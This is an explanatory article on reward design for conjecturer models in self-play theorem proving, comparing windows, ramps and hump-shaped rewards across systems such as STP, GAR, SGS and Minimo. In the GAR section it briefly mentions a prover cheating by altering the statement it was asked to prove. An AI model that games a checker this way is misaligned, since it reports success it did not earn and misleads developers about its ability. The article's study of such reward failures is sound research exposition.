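# Difficulty-band rewards for conjecturers in self-play theorem proving

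## Why rewarding provable statements produces trivial ones

Self-play theorem proving trains AI models to write mathematical proofs using exercises that the models themselves produce. One model, the *conjecturer*, writes new mathematical statements, and another, the *prover*, tries to prove them, though a single model can play both roles. A computer program checks each proof. The conjecturer is harder to train because no program can check whether a statement is a useful exercise. Developers therefore need a measurable proxy for usefulness, usually how often the prover succeeds. Under a *difficulty-band reward*, the conjecturer earns credit only for statements that the prover proves sometimes but not usually. The argument for this rule is based on the problems with simpler ones.

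### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, which is precise enough for a computer to decide whether each step is valid. Lean and Isabelle are the most relevant here. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, from Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, explains that every step must rest on earlier definitions and theorems, and ultimately on basic axioms.

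A formal statement is a mathematical claim in such a language. Here is one in Lean, from Dong and Ma's *STP* (2025):

```
theorem lean_workbook_36081 (x : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 1) : 1 + x^2 ≤ (1 + x)^2
```

In words, the statement is that if x is a real number that is at least 0 and at most 1, then 1 + x² is at most (1 + x)². The long name at the front is only a label, and `hx` names the assumption about x so that a proof can refer to it. Everything after the last colon is the conclusion. The proof is short. Expanding the right-hand side gives 1 + 2x + x², which exceeds the left-hand side by 2x, and 2x can't be negative when x is at least 0.

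A person or a model usually writes a Lean proof as a series of *tactics*, commands that each carry out a step such as simplifying an expression. The tactics generate a fully detailed proof, and a small program called the kernel checks it. The kernel only checks proofs, so a bug in a tactic can't make a false theorem pass, according to Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference*. Stricter checks exist for proofs that might exploit flaws in the surrounding software, which include unreviewed AI-generated proofs according to Lean FRO's *Validating a Lean Proof*.

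The same guide separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. Lean's kernel checks only the proof's validity, and Lean has no test for whether the statement was worth proving. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich notes that journals consider both whether a paper's mathematics is correct and whether it is interesting. Lean can certify that 17 + 18 = 35, but this establishes only correctness. It also accepts the inequality above, even though the proof never uses the assumption that x is at most 1. According to Lean FRO's *About* page, Anthropic announced a Lean formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. Lean gives a valid proof of that theorem the same verdict as a valid proof of 1 + 1 = 2.

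### Why let a model write its own exercises

Human-written formal mathematics is scarce. Mathlib, the main Lean library, holds 220,675 theorems according to the Lean community's *Mathlib statistics*, which is very little compared with the text that language models normally train on. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) compares about 500 megabytes of formal proofs, drawn from the libraries of five proof assistants, with terabytes of Python on GitHub. Logicians design expressive languages to state general ideas briefly, as Nagashima (2019) points out in *Designing Game of Theorems*, and this brevity is part of the reason the training sets are small.

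Developers can make up for the shortage of formal statements, though not of proofs, by automatically translating informal problems into formal ones. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof on 80 million such statements, according to Nature Asia (2025). But even a large set of statements helps a prover only if it can prove some of them.

The standard method for learning from statements without proofs is *expert iteration*. The prover samples many proofs, the proof assistant checks which are valid, the developers fine-tune the prover on those, and the cycle repeats. On a fixed set of statements, this works well until the prover has proved everything it can. After that, almost every attempt fails, and a failed attempt gives the prover nothing to imitate. At this stage, one of Dong and Ma's Isabelle provers had sampled 2.5 million proofs for about 79,000 statements it had not yet proved, and 131 of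 the proofs were correct, or about one in 19,000.

Nagashima had anticipated the difficulty with a thought experiment. Suppose a prover is trained on 100 theorems with known proofs and the unproven Goldbach conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes). The prover learns to prove the 100 theorems and then stops improving, because the set contains no intermediate problems between them and Goldbach. It needs a supply of conjectures that are relevant to the target but not too difficult for its current ability.

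In a game like Go, self-play provides the right level of difficulty almost automatically, because a player's own copy is always about as strong as the player. Theorem proving has no opponent. Its rules determine whether a proof is correct, but as Poesia and colleagues observe, they don't determine which statement to work on, so the conjecturer makes that choice.

### The self-play loop

One round of training goes like this:

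1. The conjecturer writes a batch of formal statements. Usually it works from a *seed statement*, an existing statement that serves as the starting point for a new one.
2. The prover samples K separate proofs of each new statement. In many systems it also attempts a fixed set of *target problems*, which are the ones the developers actually want to solve.
3. The proof assistant accepts or rejects every proof.
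4. The developers' training code updates both models. The prover learns from its accepted proofs, and the conjecturer learns from a reward for each statement it wrote.

The next round starts with the updated prover and conjecturer. The prover receives a reward of 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for a rejected one. The conjecturer's reward must be based on something other than correctness, and the K verdicts from step 3 are available without extra computation.

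Those verdicts are evidence about a quantity that nobody observes directly. The *true pass rate*, p, is the probability that one attempt by the current prover yields a proof that the proof assistant accepts. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, build their analysis on this probability. A real training run only has the *measured pass rate*, s, which is the fraction of the sampled attempts that succeeded:

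s = (number of accepted proofs) / K

If 2 of 8 attempts succeed, then s = 0.25, though p could easily be 0.15 or 0.4. The value of p depends on both the statement and the prover, so another prover, or the same one a few rounds later, will generally have a different p on the same statement.

Papers often summarise a prover's ability with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled proofs is valid. A prover can have a high pass@k even when p is low. If p = 0.01 for a statement, the chance of finding at least one valid proof in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

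### Paying for proofs, and paying for failures

If the conjecturer's reward equals s, false statements earn nothing and true ones can earn something, but statements the prover proves every time earn the most. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned the most, so it pushes the conjecturer towards these statements. An extreme case is e = e, where e is the identity element of a group, the element that leaves every other unchanged. Minimo, a system built by Poesia and colleagues, produced statements like this among its early conjectures. The proof takes one step, because everything equals itself. The statement earns the maximum reward, but the prover learns nothing from it because it would have produced the same proof anyway. A *trivial statement*, in this sense, is one that the prover proves almost every time and learns nothing from.

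Forbidding repeats wouldn't help much, because there are infinitely many different sums like 17 + 18 = 35, all equally useless. Chen and Li similarly argue that the number of provable theorems is not a sufficient training goal, because it can keep growing through closely related theorems, such as increasingly complex arithmetic problems.

A conjecturer can even produce statements that look impressive but are trivial to prove. Lean FRO warns in its documentation on axioms that a false assumption allows a proof of any statement, and so do contradictory assumptions in a theorem. For example, "If x is below 0 and above 1, then every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" is a valid theorem with a very short proof, but it has no bearing on Goldbach's conjecture.

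Conjecturers also find easy statements readily. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) describes a pipeline in which a language model generates new Lean statements. Of the 10,950 valid conjectures it produced, 3,776 were non-trivial by the paper's criterion, so roughly two thirds were trivial. A reward for provability would push such a generator further toward trivial statements.

The obvious correction is to reward difficulty instead, by setting the reward to 1 − s. The statement e = e then gets no reward, but the maximum goes to statements that the prover never proves, and the easiest such statements to write are false ones. Poesia and colleagues give 2 + 1 = 0 as typical of what their system conjectures in arithmetic, and most equalities generated at random are false. A true statement so long and tangled that the prover reaches its limits before finding a proof would score nearly as high.

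The proof assistant can't fix this reward, because it only checks individual proofs. An accepted proof establishes that the statement follows from its assumptions, but K rejected proofs establish only that those K proofs are wrong. The statement might be false, or it might be true but too hard for this prover, and the failed proofs don't distinguish the two cases. Having the prover attempt the negation as well would catch 2 + 1 = 0, but it would miss any false statement the prover can't refute.

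This is a realistic possibility. Dong and Ma examined by hand 20 randomly chosen statements that their prover had failed to prove in LeanWorkbook, a large set of problems translated from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. Thirteen were unprovable, some because the original problem had left out an assumption. The sample is small, but these statements came from real problems rather than from a conjecturer rewarded for the prover's failures.

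*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) had described the same problem outside mathematics, in programs that design practice mazes for a learning agent. A designer rewarded for the agent's failures can score well by building mazes with unreachable goals. The paper's remedy was to add a second agent and reward the designer for the gap between the two agents' scores, so that a maze neither could solve earned zero. The second agent's success is in effect evidence that the maze has a solution. In theorem proving, an accepted proof can serve the same purpose, and it is stronger evidence because it establishes that the statement is provable.

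### The difficulty band

A difficulty band uses the accepted proof in this way. Its lower edge requires at least some of the K attempts to succeed, and its upper edge rules out statements where too many do. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen et al., 2026) describes the goal as problems "neither too simple nor impossible". Dong and Ma's STP pursues this goal by looking for barely provable conjectures, while Minimo judges difficulty by how unlikely the proof was. For rewards based on the pass rate, the three schemes compare as follows.

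| Statement | True pass rate | Reward for provability | Reward for failure | Difficulty band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = e | close to 1 | highest | almost none | almost none |
| 2 + 1 = 0 | 0 | none | highest | none |
| A theorem far beyond the prover | close to 0 | almost none | close to highest | almost none |
| A theorem the prover sometimes proves | in between | partial | partial | pays |

The band gives almost no reward for the theorem far beyond the prover, even though it may be the most valuable of the four statements, because K failed proof attempts can't distinguish it from a false statement. It may earn a reward later if the prover improves enough to prove it occasionally. The theorem that the prover sometimes proves is useful now because it yields valid proofs to train on that the prover doesn't yet find reliably.

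A statement inside the band may still not be a good one, because the reward can go wrong in two ways. First, the reward depends on s, which can be an inaccurate measurement of p when there are few attempts. A single unlucky failure may put a trivial statement in the band, and several may keep a useful one out.

The other problem is that p doesn't measure how much a statement helps the prover. Even if p is known exactly and sits in the middle of the band, the statement may be difficult only because it is full of irrelevant conditions, or because this particular prover is bad at some piece of notation. Bailey and colleagues argue that this happens in practice, and that over long runs, conjecturers whose reward depends only on the pass rate end up writing artificially complex problems that don't help the prover. *CompassPlay* (2026) makes the more general objection that two tasks with the same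 success rate can exercise different skills and differ in how much they contribute to the target problems. Sampling more proofs per statement would bring s closer to p, but it wouldn't solve this problem.

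## Turning the prover's success rate into a reward

The idea of training on tasks that are neither hopeless nor already mastered came to theorem proving from robotics and games. Agents in those fields also learn mainly from success, and their developers also have to choose each practice task from an enormous range. Later systems share this idea but convert the success rate into a reward in different ways, which affects how hard the resulting statements are.

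### Goals of intermediate difficulty

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained simulated robots to reach any point in a space. One of them was a four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze. It earned 1 for getting close to the goal point and nothing otherwise, so a goal that it never reached taught it nothing. The remedy was to train only on *goals of intermediate difficulty*, meaning every goal g for which

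R_min ≤ P(the robot, as currently trained, reaches g in the time allowed) ≤ R_max

Below R_min, the robot succeeds too rarely to learn from its attempts. Without R_max, training could keep returning to a small set of goals that the robot has already mastered. The experiments set R_min to 0.1 and R_max to 0.9, but Florensa and colleagues report that any R_min between 0 and 0.25 and any R_max between 0.75 and 1 would give basically the same result. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) still uses 0.1 and 0.9 in one of its baselines.

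The probability in the formula corresponds to the true pass rate p. The robot's developers estimated it as the fraction of runs that reached each goal in the previous round of training, and used that estimate to label the goal as inside or outside the band. A separate network, the goal generator, then learned to produce more goals like the ones inside. Only about 20% of the maze robot's training goals were in the band at any time, but the robot learned less efficiently when the generator was trained to imitate every attempted goal regardless of its label.

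In this method, Florensa and colleagues assume that a robot trained on enough goals in one area will also manage the other goals in that area. That assumption doesn't carry over to mathematics, where only one of two nearly identical formal statements may be provable. The inequality 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² holds for every x from 0 to 1, but replacing ≤ with < makes it false, because the two sides are equal at x = 0. A conjecturer can therefore turn a provable statement into an unprovable one by changing one symbol, so the lower edge of the band is especially important.

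The goal generator learned by imitation. Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with AMIGo*, instead gave the task-setter a reward of its own. Their *teacher* network picks a tile in a small grid world with keys, doors and boxes, and a *student* network has to change what is on that tile, for example by moving there or picking up an object. If t is the number of steps the student takes and t* is a threshold, the teacher earns

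- +α if the student succeeds and t ≥ t*
- −β if the student succeeds sooner, or never succeeds

The best values in the paper's search were α = 0.7 and β = 0.3. The threshold t* rises by one step whenever the student reaches ten goals in a row in more than t* steps each, so a goal that once earned the teacher a reward later incurs a penalty.

AMIGo measures difficulty by the length of one successful attempt, so it doesn't need to repeat the same goal many times. Minimo doesn't need to either, because it measures difficulty by how unlikely the proof was. Most later theorem-proving systems count successes over repeated attempts, as the robot study did.

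Campero and colleagues also tried two smoother rewards for the teacher, and both did much worse. With the plain threshold, the system learned to earn some reward in all six test environments, though in only one run out of five in the hardest. A bell-shaped reward centred on t* worked only in the two easiest environments, where it took 320 million and 60 million steps, compared with 7 million and 8 million for the threshold. A reward that rose linearly up to t* and then decayed exponentially worked in none. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothness, because both alternatives gave the most reward for goals that took exactly t* steps, while the threshold gave the same reward for anything harder, provided the student succeeded.

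### A window

The simplest reward based on the pass rate is a window, which pays 1 if the measured pass rate s is between two edges and 0 otherwise. Dong and Ma's STP uses a narrow one:

r(s) = 1 if 0 < s ≤ 1/4, and 0 otherwise

A single language model plays both conjecturer and prover in STP. One round of its training loop works as follows.

1. The training code assembles the conjecturer's inputs. Each contains a seed statement that the prover has already proved, the proof, and a lemma (a smaller theorem) that the proof uses. The lemma steers the conjecturer towards related mathematics. Some inputs contain a trivial lemma instead, which leaves the conjecturer free to go in any direction. The code also limits how often any one lemma can appear, because a few very common ones would otherwise dominate.
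2. The conjecturer writes a new statement for each input. The code keeps a random selection, no larger than the number of dataset statements that remain unproved, so that conjectures never take more than half of the prover's attempts.
3. The prover samples K = 32 proofs of each conjecture and of each unproved dataset statement.
4. From the proof assistant's verdicts, the code computes s for each conjecture and selects those with 0 < s ≤ 1/4. It also applies conditions on relevance, elegance and diversity.
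5. The developers fine-tune the model to produce each selected conjecture when given the corresponding input. They also fine-tune it on accepted proofs, in its role as prover.

In an example from Dong and Ma, taken from the last round of training in Lean, the conjecturer turned the seed 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² into the claim that (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ for every x from 0 to 1 and every whole number n of at least 1. The new claim is harder than the seed, but similar techniques prove it. Dong and Ma chose the example by hand, so it doesn't show what the conjecturer typically produces.

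With 32 attempts, conjectures with 1 to 8 successes fall within the window. If the conjecturer writes the same statement more than once, the code pools the results, so the count can cover more than 32 attempts. Suppose it writes a statement twice, and the prover succeeds 6 times in the first 32 attempts and 12 times in the second 32. Separately, the first copy (s = 0.19) would be selected and the second (s = 0.375) would not. Pooling gives 18 successes in 64 attempts, or s = 0.28, so the code rejects the statement.

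STP never computes a reward as such. It selects some conjectures and fine-tunes on them, which has nearly the same effect as a reward of 1 for the selected ones and 0 for the rest. The reason is visible in REINFORCE, one of the basic reinforcement learning methods. If the conjecturer wrote statement cᵢ from input zᵢ and earned rᵢ, REINFORCE changes the model's parameters in the direction

Σᵢ rᵢ ∇ log π(cᵢ | zᵢ)

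where π(cᵢ | zᵢ) is the probability that the model writes cᵢ when given zᵢ, and ∇ log π(cᵢ | zᵢ) is the change in parameters that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. When every rᵢ is 0 or 1, the terms with rᵢ = 0 vanish, and what remains is the sum of ∇ log π over the selected statements. Ordinary fine-tuning on those statements follows the same direction. Bailey and colleagues point out the same equivalence for provers, whose reward is also either 0 or 1.

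The match is exact only for the first update after sampling, because after that the model has changed but the selected statements have not. STP's diversity condition also gives some selected conjectures more weight than others. But the comparison still explains two features of the method. A conjecture that the prover proved once counts as much as one it proved eight times, so the window itself doesn't push the conjecturer towards its harder end. A rejected conjecture has no direct effect on the model and becomes less likely only because the selected ones become more likely.

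*Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) uses a much wider window. One model writes questions and another answers them, with no answer key for some types of problem. The question-writer earns 0 if all N sampled answers match or if none do, and 1 otherwise. Agreement between answers replaces the proof check, but it is a weaker test because a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

### A ramp with a floor

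A ramp pays more for harder statements, down to a floor where the reward drops to nothing:

r(s) = 1 − s if s > 0, and r(0) = 0

This is the 1 − s reward for failure, except for statements that the prover never proves. It needs no explicit upper edge because the reward is already 0 at s = 1. *CompassPlay* describes this as a common difficulty reward. Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), a self-play system in which one language model writes and solves programming tasks, also uses it.

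In *GAR*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) apply the ramp to Lean. Their conjecturer, which they call a statement fuser, takes two problems written in ordinary mathematical language from a collection of 793,243 and combines them into a harder one. A separate model translates the result into Lean, and the code discards translations that aren't valid Lean statements. The prover then attempts 16 proofs of each remaining statement. If at least one succeeds, the conjecturer's reward is 1 − s multiplied by a factor that penalises a form of cheating in which the prover alters the statement. The highest possible reward is therefore 15/16, for a statement with one successful proof.

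SGS, the system that Bailey and colleagues built, adds an explicit upper edge to the ramp. Its loop also starts from a different place than STP's. The conjecturer sees a target problem that the prover has *not* yet solved, and its instructions ask for a simpler, related statement that would be useful for proving the target. In each round:

- the conjecturer writes one new statement for each unsolved problem in a set of 3,323 targets
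- the prover makes 8 attempts at every target and every new statement
- a new statement earns nothing if s = 0, or if s is among the highest 30% in the batch
- any other new statement earns 1 − s, multiplied by a quality score from a language model called the Guide

Such seeds help keep the new statements relevant to the targets. STP's seeds have the advantage that each comes with a valid proof, which the conjecturer can use for ideas.

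GAR and SGS both rescale the rewards within each batch before updating the conjecturer, but they use different methods, so the ramp has a different effect in each. GAR subtracts the batch's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. SGS subtracts the lowest reward and divides by the gap between the lowest and highest, so the rewards run from 0 to 1.

If the prover proves three statements in a batch in 0%, 75% and 25% of its attempts, the ramp gives them rewards of 0, 0.25 and 0.75, leaving aside the two systems' other conditions. GAR rescales these to about −1.07, −0.27 and 1.34, while SGS rescales them to 0, 0.33 and 1. A negative value makes the conjecturer less likely to produce that statement in future, so GAR discourages both the unproved statement and the easy one, while SGS ignores the unproved statement and slightly encourages the easy one. GAR has no explicit upper edge,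 but its rescaling partly serves as one by penalising any statement too easy to earn the batch's average reward. It also penalises false statements, as AMIGo's −β did impossible goals.

### A hump

A hump pays most for statements in the middle and less towards both ends. The usual formula is

r(s) = s(1 − s)

which is highest at s = 0.5 and zero at both 0 and 1. Researchers on curriculum learning, the study of which tasks to train on and in what order, call p(1 − p) the *learnability* of a task. *No Regrets* (2024) takes the definition from earlier work by Tzannetos and colleagues. They had shown, for two simple learning settings, that always choosing the task with the highest p(1 − p) amounts to choosing the one with the greatest expected improvement at that step. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) uses the same quantity to measure whether game levels suit an agent's current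 ability.

The formula is also the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, which measures how inconsistent the results are. Many reinforcement learning methods for language models compare attempts at the same question and reinforce the ones that did better than average. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, none did better than average. The chance that two attempts give different results is 2p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half.

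Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, make a more general argument. Let J be the model's expected success on a question. After one small training step of size β, the improvement in J is approximately β‖∇J‖², where ‖∇J‖ is the length of the gradient, the direction of steepest improvement. Under an assumption about which quantities are uncorrelated, they prove that

‖∇J‖² ≤ G · p(1 − p)

where G depends on how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters. So if p is close to 0 or 1, and G isn't unusually large, a training step can't improve the model much.

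This is an upper limit on improvement. It gives a good reason to avoid statements at the two extremes, but it doesn't show that a statement with p = 0.5 will help, since the actual improvement could be far below the limit. It also doesn't show whether practising one statement helps with a different target. And the limit depends on how the model learns. Foster and colleagues note that GRPO, a widely used training method, divides each comparison by the standard deviation of the results, which removes the dependence on p(1 − p). GAR trains its prover with a variant of GRPO that includes this division, so the argument gives little reason for GAR to aim for statements with p near 0.5.

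LILO uses the hump to choose among existing questions, not to train a model to write new ones. It usually samples four times as many questions as it needs, makes eight attempts at each, and trains on the quarter with the highest ŝ = s(1 − s). On a set of competition mathematics problems, one of the training methods tested reached 24.9% accuracy with this selection and 22.8% without it. With selection, it also matched its best accuracy without selection in 3.2 times fewer training steps. The step count excludes the extra attempts used to choose questions, although Foster and colleagues argue that these take little extra compute when training already uses many attempts per question.

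The evidence for giving a question-writer a hump-shaped reward is weaker. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) changed AZR's reward to a tent shape, which rises linearly to 1 at s = 0.5 and then falls linearly to 0. Final accuracy on their validation problems fell by 2%. They note that another system, R-Zero, had used the same shape successfully, and conclude that its gains probably came from other components. The experiment covers programming tasks and small models, so it can't settle which shape is best for theorem proving. But it is evidence against assuming that a 50% success rate is the right target just because the formula peaks there.

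### Fixed edges and moving edges

STP's upper edge is fixed at 1/4, while SGS's depends on the rest of the batch, so the two rules can treat the same statement in opposite ways. Two invented batches of ten statements illustrate this, with each number giving the successes out of 8 attempts.

- Easy batch: 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8
- Hard batch: 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3

In the easy batch, no statement has a pass rate of 1/4 or less, so a fixed edge at 1/4 leaves the conjecturer with nothing to learn from. The batch rule removes only the three statements with 8 successes. The other seven earn a reward, and the statement with 3 successes earns the most. The conjecturer can therefore learn which of these statements were hardest and move towards harder ones.

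In the hard batch, the fixed edge accepts the five statements with 1 or 2 successes. The batch rule accepts only the three with 1 success, because the two with 2 successes are among the easiest 30% of the batch. Those two receive no reward, even though a statement with 7 successes received one in the easy batch.

A batch rule always compares the conjecturer's statements with its other recent ones, so "too easy" has no fixed meaning. The rule can also fail at the hard end. If the prover fails on more than 70% of the batch, every statement it proved is among the top 30% of pass rates, and the rule as written rewards none of them. A fixed cutoff would still accept the harder ones. CompassPlay keeps SGS's batch rule in its Lean experiments, but only to decide which statements are eligible for a reward. It replaces 1 − s with a different score to set the size of each reward.

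### What each shape pays for

The table gives the reward for selected numbers of successes in 8 attempts, before any rescaling. It also applies the robot study's edges of 0.1 and 0.9 as a window. The values for the ramp with a batch edge are for a hypothetical batch in which the easiest 30% of statements are those with 5 or more successes. The hump is multiplied by 4 so that its peak is 1, like the tent's.

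| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide window (0.1 to 0.9) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| STP's window (above 0, up to 1/4) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ramp with a floor (GAR's difficulty factor) | 0 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ramp with a floor and a batch edge (SGS's solve-rate reward) | 0 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Hump, 4s(1 − s) | 0 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
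| Tent with its peak at 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Every row gives zero reward for 0 or 8 successes, so all six rewards exclude false statements and the most trivial ones. They differ in how they reward 1 to 7 successes. The wide window rewards all the remaining statements equally, so a conjecturer can get the full reward with fairly easy ones. STP's window rewards only hard statements but doesn't distinguish between them.

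When a conjecturer's statements are hard, the ramp encourages harder ones, while the hump encourages easier ones. Compared with a statement that has 2 successes, a harder version with 1 success gets a slightly higher reward under the ramp, and an easier version with 4 gets a higher reward under the hump. The hump also gives the same reward for 2 successes as for 6, whereas the plain ramp gives three times as much for 2 as for 6.

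Under the ramp and STP's window, a statement with a single success earns the maximum reward, but it would earn nothing if that attempt had also failed. Under the hump, the drop would be smaller, from 0.44 to 0. Because the prover's attempts vary by chance, the true pass rate that earns the most on average also depends on K.

### The prover's own filter

STP, GAR and SGS also use the measured pass rate to choose which of the current statements contribute proofs to the prover's next update. This filter is separate from the difficulty band, which affects what kinds of statement the conjecturer will write more often.

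All three systems set the filter's upper limit at about one half. STP trains its prover on accepted proofs only when the statement's pass rate is below 1/2, and treats the rest as trivial. SGS accepts statements with a pass rate of at most 1/2. GAR excludes statements with a pass rate of 0 or above 1/2. STP and SGS don't need an explicit lower limit, since their provers learn only from accepted proofs and an unproved statement has none.

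The filter doesn't require a conjecturer. In STP and SGS, it also applies to statements from the original dataset, and Bailey and colleagues used it in a baseline that trained only on the target problems. LILO's selection rule is also a filter of this kind, because it chooses questions for the model that answers them.

In STP, the filter admits more statements than the band does. If the prover proves a conjecture in 12 of its 32 attempts (s = 0.375), it trains on those proofs, but the conjecturer doesn't train on the statement because s is above 1/4. The two limits coincide only at the end of the run, when Dong and Ma retrain the model from its original starting point. For this they use the initial training data and the accepted proofs of statements with a pass rate of at most 1/4, with no more than 16 different proofs per statement.

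A ramp can create the opposite mismatch, where the conjecturer earns reward for a statement that the prover's filter rejects. In GAR, a statement that the prover proves in 12 of 16 attempts has a raw difficulty reward of 0.25, but its pass rate of 0.75 is too high for the filter. GAR's rescaling subtracts the average, which usually turns such a small reward into a penalty. SGS doesn't subtract the average, so in a batch of mostly easy statements, its conjecturer can earn reward for a statement with 6 successes out of 8 even though the prover discards all six proofs.

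## Measuring difficulty by how unlikely the proof was

To measure a pass rate, the prover has to attempt the same statement many times. Minimo, by Poesia and colleagues, instead gets a difficulty score from a single successful search. Its training code calculates how probable the proof was under the prover's current policy and treats an improbable proof as a sign of a hard statement.

### Starting from the axioms

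Minimo learns without human-written theorems or proofs. Its developers supply only the axioms of one domain: arithmetic, group theory or propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if"). One language model acts as both conjecturer and prover. It starts with random parameters, so without constraints it would write meaningless strings of characters.

Minimo avoids this with *constrained decoding*. As the model writes a statement, a separate program works out which continuations could still make it well formed, and the model chooses only among those. After "2 + 1 =", for example, the program allows 0 but rules out a second equals sign, because a number has to come next. Every statement is therefore well formed from the first round, but it can easily be false.

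The prover looks for proofs with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree whose branches are possible sequences of proof steps. The search repeatedly picks a promising branch, extends it, estimates how likely the new position is to lead to a proof, and uses that estimate to decide where to look next. The language model supplies these estimates, as well as a probability for each possible next step, called its *policy*. The search stops after 1,000 expansions if it hasn't found a proof.

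### A score from one proof

The probability of a whole proof is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If a proof has three steps, to which the policy gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its probability is 0.01. Such products quickly become tiny, so Minimo uses their logarithm, the *log-likelihood*:

log π(proof) = log π(a₁ | s₁) + log π(a₂ | s₂) + … + log π(aₙ | sₙ)

Here aᵢ is the i-th step, and sᵢ is the state of the proof just before it. For the three-step proof, the log-likelihood is about −4.6 (natural logarithm). A score near 0 means the prover was almost certain to write the proof, and a more negative score means a harder statement.

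The training code then ranks all the proofs in a batch by likelihood. It labels the statements with the least likely 10% of proofs "hard", those with the most likely 50% "trivial", and the rest "easy". If the search finds no proof of a statement, the statement gets none of these labels. Here is an invented batch with ten proved statements.

| Statement | Probability of its proof | Log-likelihood | Label |
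|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | −0.2 | trivial |
| 2 | 0.67 | −0.4 | trivial |
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.7 | trivial |
| 4 | 0.33 | −1.1 | trivial |
| 5 | 0.22 | −1.5 | trivial |
| 6 | 0.10 | −2.3 | easy |
| 7 | 0.05 | −3.0 | easy |
| 8 | 0.017 | −4.1 | easy |
| 9 | 0.004 | −5.5 | easy |
| 10 | 0.0001 | −9.2 | hard |

Next, the code trains the conjecturer to write each of these statements when given its label. In the following round, the code gives it the label "hard" and it writes a statement to match. The conjecturer therefore never receives a numerical reward. STP trains its conjecturer only on statements inside its window, whereas Minimo also uses the trivial ones, because they help the conjecturer learn the difference between the labels.

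The result is still a difficulty band, with the requirement that the search find a proof as its lower edge and the 10% cutoff as its upper edge. Like the upper edge in SGS, that cutoff depends on the rest of the batch, but Minimo calculates it only from proved statements. Many failed proof attempts in a batch therefore can't push every proved statement out of the band, whereas they can under the SGS rule.

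### One proof compared with many attempts

The log-likelihood distinguishes between statements that would have the same pass rate. With 8 attempts, the lowest measured pass rate above zero is 1/8, so all the hardest provable statements share it. Minimo's score separates a proof with probability 1 in 100 from one with probability 1 in 10,000. A prover that sampled whole proofs would have about a 0.3% chance of finding the less likely proof in 32 attempts. A tree search has a better chance, because it can abandon a bad branch without starting again.

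But the score describes one proof, and a statement usually has many. If the prover wrote proofs step by step without searching, its true pass rate would be the sum over all of them:

p = Σ π(proof), over every valid proof of the statement

The probability of any single proof can be far below p. Suppose a proof needs five steps that work in any order, and the prover always picks at random among the steps that remain. Each order has probability 1/5 × 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/120, or a log-likelihood of about −4.8. That would make the statement one of the harder ones in the table above, even though the prover succeeds every time because all 120 orders are valid.

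The search may also find a roundabout proof and miss a much simpler one, which makes the statement look harder than it is. Because the policy guides the search, the search tends to try likely proofs first, but it isn't guaranteed to find the most likely one.

Longer proofs also tend to count as harder, because every step that isn't certain lowers the total log-likelihood. Ten routine steps with a probability of 0.8 each give −2.2, while a single surprising step with a probability of 0.15 gives −1.9, so the one-step proof counts as slightly easier.

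Finally, the labels are relative to the batch. If the prover improves until the ten proofs in a batch have probabilities between 0.90 and 0.99, the training code still labels one of the ten statements hard. Training the conjecturer on that label could make the next batch slightly harder, but only if the label reflects a real difference that the conjecturer can learn.

### Learning from failed searches

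Early in training, most searches fail, because most of the statements are false or too hard. Even if the prover managed to prove 100 of the 200 conjectures in a round, only ten of them would be labelled hard. Minimo gets more examples through *hindsight relabelling*, which turns a failed search for one theorem into a successful proof of another. For the false conjecture 2 + 1 = 0, it works like this:

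1. The conjecturer writes 2 + 1 = 0, and the prover starts searching for a proof.
2. The search applies the axioms for addition. Since 1 is the number after 0, 2 + 1 is the number after 2 + 0, which is the number after 2. The search has now derived 2 + 1 = 3.
3. It runs out of expansions without proving 2 + 1 = 0.
4. The training code looks back through the search tree, finds 2 + 1 = 3, and treats it as if it had been the goal all along. The steps leading to it are a valid proof.
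5. The prover trains on this proof. The conjecturer trains on the statement 2 + 1 = 3, with a label based on how likely the proof was.

The technique adapts Hindsight Experience Replay, a 2017 method for training agents such as robot arms. If an arm pushes a block to the wrong place, the attempt becomes a successful example of pushing a block to that place. The mathematical version has the further advantage that every statement it adds is true, so the conjecturer gets examples of provable statements even when almost everything it writes is false. Some may be theorems it was unlikely to write on its own.

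### Harder, but mostly longer

Poesia and colleagues trained Minimo separately in each of the three domains, with three random seeds in each. Each run had five rounds of 200 conjectures, for a total of only 1,000. They also trained a version without hindsight relabelling.

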